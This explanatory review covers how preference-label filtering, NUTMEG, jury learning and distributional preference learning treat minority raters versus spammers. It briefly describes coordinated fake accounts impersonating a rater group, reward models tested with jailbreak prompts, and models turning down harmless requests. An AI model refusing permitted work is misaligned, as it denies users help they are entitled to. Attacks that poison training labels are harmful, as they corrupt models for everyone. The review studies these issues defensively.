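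Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect when considered separately. Their combination did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe or to be unsure about it, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call it unsafe. A developer who checked a filter's effects on women as a whole, and on Asian raters as a whole, could miss both groups because the differences might cancel out. (Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but their text and their chart captions give it in opposite directions.)

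In the most recent and largest of these studies, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. They estimate that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black raters rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did. These estimates come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases their ratings differed.

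### What happens to the trained model

Ali and colleagues also tested what a model learns when the developer removes this disagreement. They trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers. Averaged over the seven models, the toxicity score fell by these amounts compared with no training:

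| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings removed most of the benefit. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. But raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set would have contained only about 260 of the 1,761. Training on so few examples might have had little effect whatever the ratings were.

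Average ratings did better than the first rater's rating, and the number of examples can't explain the difference because both methods give one rating for each answer. This comparison is better evidence that the other raters' opinions are worth having, but it doesn't show that dissent in particular is valuable, because averaging also reduces random error.

Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on ratings from white or liberal raters scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from Black or conservative raters. These differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points, much smaller than the difference between keeping every rating and keeping only unanimous ones.

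A lower toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that the model treats any particular group better. Sap and colleagues came closer to testing this with Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On the anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe the test as a pilot. The result suggests that a trained system can reflect some people's judgements more than others', but not that filtering was the cause.

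Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, measured how cleaning affects different groups. They trained and tested more than 26,000 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They corrected the labels by reversing every one that a program flagged as a probable error.

Correcting labels usually improved accuracy, but its effect on fairness depended on the measure. It tended to make groups more equal on one measure, which in lending would be the share of creditworthy people who get a loan. It tended to make them less equal on another, which would be the share of approved borrowers who are creditworthy. Both effects were stronger when Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two characteristics, such as white men and Black women.

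They found that missing values were more common for disadvantaged groups, but they didn't find enough evidence that label errors were too. Cleaning can therefore affect groups differently even if their labels are about equally likely to be flagged. These datasets contain facts about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are the people the data describes, so the results may not apply to raters' opinions.

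None of these studies ran a direct test for preference labels, which would involve training one model on all the labels and another on the filtered ones, then asking members of each group to judge both models' answers.

### The case for removing disagreement

Filters remove careless and inconsistent answers as well as sincere disagreement. Ali and colleagues excluded about 25% of the people they recruited for failing attention checks, finishing a 15-minute task in under five minutes, or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people contradicted their own earlier ratings of the same material. A developer who kept all of these labels to preserve diversity would also keep a lot of noise.

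Unclear tasks cause disagreement too. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, defend minority opinions but list many other reasons why raters disagree. Two careful people may label a photograph differently because only one of them counts a picture of a bird as a "bird". In an experiment they describe, people asked whether an outfit broke a dress code were less willing to say yes than people asked whether it matched the description the code was based on. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, more than half wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know the purpose of the labels. A developer who keeps both answers to an ambiguous question still doesn't know how either rater would have answered a clear one.

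Demographic differences also explain only part of the disagreement. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each considered alone, were poor predictors of how raters disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within each group agreed on toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and in the other groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A rater who disagrees with the majority does not necessarily speak for a demographic group, and many members of that group will disagree with them.

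Keeping spammers can distort the result as much as removing genuine raters. Suppose 60% of the 104 genuine raters in DICES-350 call a conversation unsafe, and all 19 spammers click "safe". The share who call it unsafe falls to just under 51%, and three more such spammers would bring it below half. If the genuine raters who call it unsafe come mostly from one group, the spammers have reduced that group's influence on the result.

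A developer may have good reason not to teach a model some sincere opinions. The raters in Sap and colleagues' first study who saw little wrong with the anti-Black posts may have been honest. Removing their labels is a decision about values, and a developer can defend it on those grounds. But an agreement filter removes labels without anyone examining the opinions behind them, and it would be just as likely to remove an unpopular warning about racism.

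It is often hard to tell which of these cases applies. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from mistakes in following instructions. Methods designed to protect dissent could also help developers exclude it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that predicts each rater's judgements separately, to preserve views that a majority vote would hide. The paper warns that a developer could use the same predictions to find the raters who disagree most and give them less weight, which might marginalise them further than a majority vote does.

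How much useful information a filter removes depends partly on the raters' instructions. If the developer asked raters to apply a written policy, a rater who followed a personal opinion made an error, even if a sincere one, and correcting it loses little. If the developer asked for opinions, the same correction removes information the developer wanted. But written policies don't remove bias. Sap and colleagues note that many hate-speech dataset creators gave raters detailed definitions, and that some chose raters for their liberal views. Other researchers nevertheless found bias against African American English in some of the resulting datasets.

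## How can minority views be kept while bad labels are kept out?

A sincere rater with an unusual opinion and a careless rater may disagree with the majority equally often, so the developer has to look for other patterns of agreement. The sincere rater will usually make the same choice when shown the same pair of answers again, and will usually agree with other raters who share her outlook. A rater who clicks at random will do these things only by chance.

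### Two groups and a spammer

Suppose seven raters judge ten pairs of answers. Six pairs concern everyday matters on which every attentive rater agrees. The other four concern lending money within a family. Dora, Emil, Farid and Greta prefer answers that recommend a written agreement. Hana and Idris would find such an agreement insulting and prefer answers that leave it out. Jon clicks at random. A week later, all seven judge the same pairs again:

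| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with the most similar rater | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, Emil, Farid, Greta | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hana, Idris | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Jon | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A filter that required 70% agreement with the majority would remove Hana and Idris along with Jon. The other two columns distinguish Hana and Idris from Jon.

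Real raters are less consistent, and ten pairs are too few to rule out chance agreement. Two random clickers match on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time, so in a crowd of 100 random clickers, each would match about five others that closely. With 30 shared pairs, only about 7% of the clickers would match anyone else on at least 80% of the pairs.

Some spammers give perfectly consistent answers when they are shown the same pair twice. In the spam-filter study by Fleisig and colleagues, the spammers who stood out gave nearly fixed answers and were less random than genuine raters. If the developer swaps the left and right answers at the second showing, a rater who always clicks on the left will pick the other answer and be exposed. This doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, so the developer also needs control pairs in which the longer answer is plainly wrong.

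In their paper on perspectivism, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend checks of this kind instead of filtering by agreement. They suggest testing whether each rater answers the same question consistently, using several rounds of qualification tasks, and including control questions on which no reasonable person could disagree. The choice of control questions matters, since Hana would fail one about written agreements between brothers because of her opinion. They also recommend an "unsure" option. Without one, an honest rater with no opinion must still pick an answer, and may pick a different one next time.

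### NUTMEG

Ivey and colleagues turned the comparison with similar raters into a statistical model, NUTMEG, which extends MACE by allowing each group of raters its own right answers. A rater who is trying gives her group's answer, and one who is spamming picks according to personal habit:

P(rater gives answer a) = θ × [1 if a is her group's answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × (how often she picks a when spamming)

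As in MACE, the rater's competence score θ is the probability that she is trying. The software estimates the groups' answers and the raters' scores together.

Under MACE, if the majority's answers are taken as the truth and spamming is treated as a coin toss, Hana's six matches out of ten give θ + (1 − θ)/2 = 0.6, so her θ is 0.2, barely above Jon's 0. Measured against the answers she shares with Idris, her θ is 1, while Jon's stays at 0 whichever group he belongs to.

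Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated raters, whose real opinions they knew. They created 500 items with two possible answers and 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The groups' true answers differed on some items. Each item received five labels, and the average rater spammed up to a quarter of the time.

NUTMEG recovered most of the majority's and the minority's answers, however often the two groups disagreed. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related methods recovered the majority's answers but got more of the minority's wrong as the groups disagreed on more of the items. A method that reports one answer per item can't avoid this. If the groups differ on 40% of items and the method always gives the majority's answer, it gets the minority's answer wrong on that 40%.

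NUTMEG's competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25% reduced accuracy on the minority's answers by about 4%. The model also overestimated disagreement when real disagreement was rare, so it can credit a minority with opinions its members don't hold.

A second simulation varied the size of the minority and the number of raters per item. The groups disagreed on 20% of the items, and the average rater spammed 10% of the time. The table shows NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's answers:

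| Raters per item | Minority is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

The groups agree on 80% of items here, so copying the majority's answers would be right for the minority about 80% of the time. For a 10% minority, NUTMEG does worse than that with three or five raters per item. This is because, if the developer assigns five raters at random, about 59% of items have no minority rater, so the model has to estimate the minority's answer from other items. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure each group labels enough items, which helps more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

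The researchers also tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They used it to clean the ratings, trained small text classifiers to predict each group's answers, and compared the predictions with the ratings of people whose labels they hadn't used in training. For politeness, the classifiers came significantly closer to the real spread of answers than those trained on MACE's labels, majority votes or uncleaned ratings. This held when they grouped raters by age, education or gender, but not by race.

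For offensiveness, no method did significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to differences between people that don't match demographic groups, such as whether a person minds swearing in a compliment. They also excluded any group that supplied 5% or less of the ratings, so the results don't cover the smallest minorities.

### Unknown groups and false ones

NUTMEG needs each rater's group as an input. Ivey and colleagues point out that software could group raters by their behaviour, but they didn't test this. Asking raters about their background means collecting personal data, and the questions may miss what matters. For example, Hana and Idris might share a view of family debts but differ in age, race and education.

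The model assumes no connection between one group's answers and another's, so in effect it checks each rater only against her own group. If Hana were the only member of her group, the model would have nothing to check her against.

Coordinated accounts can exploit this by repeating their answers and agreeing with one another, which is the behavior the test uses to identify a sincere minority. If a group has 15 genuine members, 16 false accounts claiming to belong to it can outvote them, though they would make up only about a tenth of a pool with 150 genuine raters. Protecting small groups therefore makes them easier to impersonate. Letting software find the groups could make the problem worse, because accounts with one owner may form the tightest cluster in the data. Before giving a group its own answers, the developer needs evidence from outside the labels that its members are separate people.

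### Cutoffs and validation sets for each group

A developer who already filters raters by an agreement score can set a different cutoff for each group. Suppose 900 genuine raters belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. Agreement with the whole pool averages 85% in the large group and 70% in the small one, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single cutoff at 70% removes about one rater from the large group and 50 from the small one.

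Suppose the developer instead sets each group's cutoff three standard deviations below that group's own average, at 70% for the large group and 55% for the small one. This removes about one rater from the large group and probably nobody from the small one. Raters who click at random agree about half the time, so they will usually still fail in both groups. But a careless rater with 60% agreement now passes in the small group, and anyone who learns the rule has a reason to claim to belong to that group.

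One can do the same with influence scores by drawing validation sets from several groups. In the earlier numbered-list example, 40 of 50 training labels favoured a list, and so did nine of the ten trusted comparisons. A label for plain text scored +0.5, which marked it as harmful. Suppose a second group supplies its own ten comparisons, and only three favour the list. Against those comparisons, the same label scores −2.5, which marks it as very helpful.

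Pooling the two sets would hide this. If 90% of the pooled comparisons came from the first group, the list would win 84% of them and the plain-text label would score +0.2, so it would still count as harmful. The developer has to keep the sets apart and flag only the labels that look harmful on all of them. Each extra set adds little work, since Min and colleagues needed only 50 to 100 validation examples.

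The rule works well when the groups agree, because a mistaken label then looks harmful to every group. On a divisive question it may flag nothing, since a mistaken label from one group looks like a sincere answer from the other. It also lets any group block a removal, which is a problem if an attacker supplies one of the validation sets. The case for both group cutoffs and separate validation sets rests mainly on arithmetic like this, not experiments with trained models.

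Both methods still leave a developer with flagged labels to review by hand. Reviewers often can't tell dissent from error by looking at the label, but the rater's reason may help. Ivey and colleagues report that Weber-Genzel and colleagues separated errors from valid disagreement by collecting raters' explanations and having people evaluate them. They covered only one task, judging how two sentences relate, and the process took more effort than ordinary labelling. A developer could limit the extra work by asking for reasons only on flagged labels, and could include a reviewer who shares the dissenter's background.

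### Models that predict individual raters

All of these methods select which labels to keep. A model trained on those labels may still average differing opinions into a single score unless it is designed to preserve the differences.

Jury learning trains a model to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer then chooses a jury, such as one where a third of the members share Hana's view, and the model combines their predicted answers. This makes the choice of whose opinion counts explicit, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels. *Jury Learning* (2022) reports that more diverse juries changed the result for 14% of items in a test on detecting toxic comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. The researchers also built a tool that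 finds the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

Movva and colleagues tried a narrower version on preference labels from Community Alignment. Raters differed most over whether they liked paragraphs or lists, so the researchers gave each rater a personal weight for that feature and kept everything else the same for everyone. Learning from 16 of a rater's conversations raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but this method lets the developer decide in advance what to personalise. The researchers picked formatting because it carries little risk, whereas tailoring political answers could confine people to views they already hold.

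Models that predict each rater's labels also reproduce that rater's bad labels. Ivey and colleagues warn that methods trained on every rater's labels tend to overweight mistakes and deliberate sabotage, and they suggest removing this noise with NUTMEG first.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model trained without information about who gave each label ranks answers by Borda count, if comparisons are unlimited and evenly sampled. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

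Training on pairwise comparisons can lose a minority's most important preference. In one example, a company trains a chatbot on college admissions using its customers' choices between answers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose one unit of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain ten. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

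Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many labels are collected, because the data doesn't contain enough information. They also caution that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, since the people who hold them may be extremists. Under Borda count, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, a problem well known from voting theory.

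Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises:

loss = −log Φ((μ of chosen − μ of rejected) / √(σ² of chosen + σ² of rejected))

The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If the chosen answer has a mean of 2, the rejected one has a mean of 1, and both have a σ of 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer the first. With a σ of 2 for both, it predicts only 64%. Evenly divided labels therefore train the model to predict split opinion, even if one answer has the higher mean.

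A developer can use the spread to avoid divisive answers by scoring each one at its 1st percentile. An answer with a mean of 2 and a σ of 2 then scores about −2.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5 scores about −0.2. The second answer wins despite its lower mean because hardly anyone strongly objects to it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They hid from the reward model which instruction each label followed. They then gave it jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The last two rows of the table use a version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores:

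| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the range made the reward model safer only when the model scored answers by the bottom of that range. Switching from the average to the bottom did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness, but the model was already two points less accurate than standard training when it used the average. The method also detected that the labels followed different instructions. The answers explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 53% for the harmlessness labels, but only 41% for the two combined.

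The hidden difference in this test was the instruction given to raters, so the test doesn't show how well the method protects groups of raters. The method's advantage over NUTMEG is that it doesn't require a record of who the raters are. But careless labeling also widens the range of scores, and the model can't distinguish it from sincere disagreement. Scoring answers by the lowest 1% could protect a small minority from answers it finds harmful, but it could also let a few spammers or attackers block a good answer.

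### How far the tests go

Few of these remedies have reached the training of a language model:

| Remedy | Tested on |
|---|---|
| NUTMEG | Simulated raters, and classifiers for politeness and offensiveness |
| Jury learning | Classifiers for toxic comments |
| Personal weights for formatting | Predictions of raters' choices between answers |
| Distributional preference learning | Reward models |
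| Behaviour checks, then keeping every rating | Seven language models trained with DPO |

The last row is the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, in which keeping disagreement among attentive raters worked better than taking a majority vote. It is the closest of these tests to what a developer would do in practice, though nobody asked minority raters whether the trained models served them better. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) also tests only reward models in its language experiments, using the same two measures as Siththaranjan and colleagues.

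Evaluation is a weak point too. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite a review by Plank that found most papers on preserving disagreement still evaluate models against majority labels. A model that represented minority views well would score lower on such a test.

### One truth, many perspectives, or overruling

Researchers also disagree about what the labels are for. In the older view, labels are imperfect measurements of a single truth, so disagreement is an error to remove. Dawid and Skene's method and MACE both assume a single truth.

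Perspectivists hold that variation between raters is information worth keeping. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift towards this view for subjective and ambiguous tasks. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues defend it by distinguishing statistical bias from prejudice. A rater whose answers lie far from the average is statistically biased, but she may be the only one who knows the community that a post insults, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

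Others accept that a preference is sincere and overrule it anyway. Movva and colleagues did this when they reversed LMArena votes against refusals, calling those votes "misaligned".

These views conflict less on a factual question. Suppose raters compare two answers about whether a loan at 2% a month costs more over a year than one at 20% a year. It does, since 2% a month comes to 24% even without compounding. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the developer should correct them. The single-truth view is right here, but applying it by majority vote would select the wrong answer. Disagreement is still a useful warning that the question may be unclear. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that people disagree even on tasks that look clear-cut.

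Perspectivism works best on questions of taste. Raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to prose by a wide margin, so treating the majority's choice as the truth would give everyone lists, including the 18% of raters who prefer paragraphs. It is hard to think of a good reason to overrule either group.

The question about lending money to a brother involves values as well as taste, but an answer can avoid picking a side by recommending clear terms and adding that some families would prefer to treat the money as a gift. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues make a similar point with two raters, one who wants an answer free of discrimination and one who wants a short answer. A third answer could satisfy both, but a developer who records only which of two answers won may never discover it.

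Safety questions are harder. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed, and most voters prefer the answer that explains it. Under the single-truth view with majority voting, the model should comply. Preserving the spread of opinion doesn't resolve this, because the model must either help or refuse. On LMArena, a refusal won about 35% of comparisons, so a model that reproduced that split would help about two times in three. Personalisation would be worse, because it would help the users who wanted to break in.

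The best argument for overruling these voters is that this answer puts the neighbour at risk, and the neighbour has no vote. A preference between a list and a paragraph mainly affects the person reading it. But voters may also dislike refusals because models turn down harmless requests, and a developer who reversed every vote against a refusal would discard that complaint too. The developer should therefore overrule only preferences that put others at risk.

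Perspectivists can accept that some labels are wrong. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues say that annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and that developers should state such limits openly before labelling begins. The remaining dispute is over who sets the limits.

### Who decides

The developer usually decides whose judgments count, often without saying so. Using a majority vote is also a choice, because it counts everyone equally, including people who know nothing about the subject. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. Medical questions require people with medical training, while questions about a community's rules require the views of all its members. The researchers count lived experience as expertise, so the people an insult targets may judge it better than a larger group of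 strangers.

By that reasoning, authority should vary with the question. Whoever can do the calculation should decide what a loan costs, and the reader should decide on formatting. The people who could be harmed have the strongest claim to be heard on safety, but they may not use the product or work for the company that makes it. Governments can act for them, as China does by listing the risks that a preferred answer in a safety pair may not contain. A government can also use that power to suppress dissent, and the Chinese list includes political offences.

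No matter who makes a decision, people can contest it only if they can see it. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend publishing the limits placed on raters, the reasons for discarding data and, where possible, each rater's individual labels. They also want affected people to help design the task as well as label the data. They acknowledge that this is slow, that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly, and that it may burden minorities who get nothing in return.
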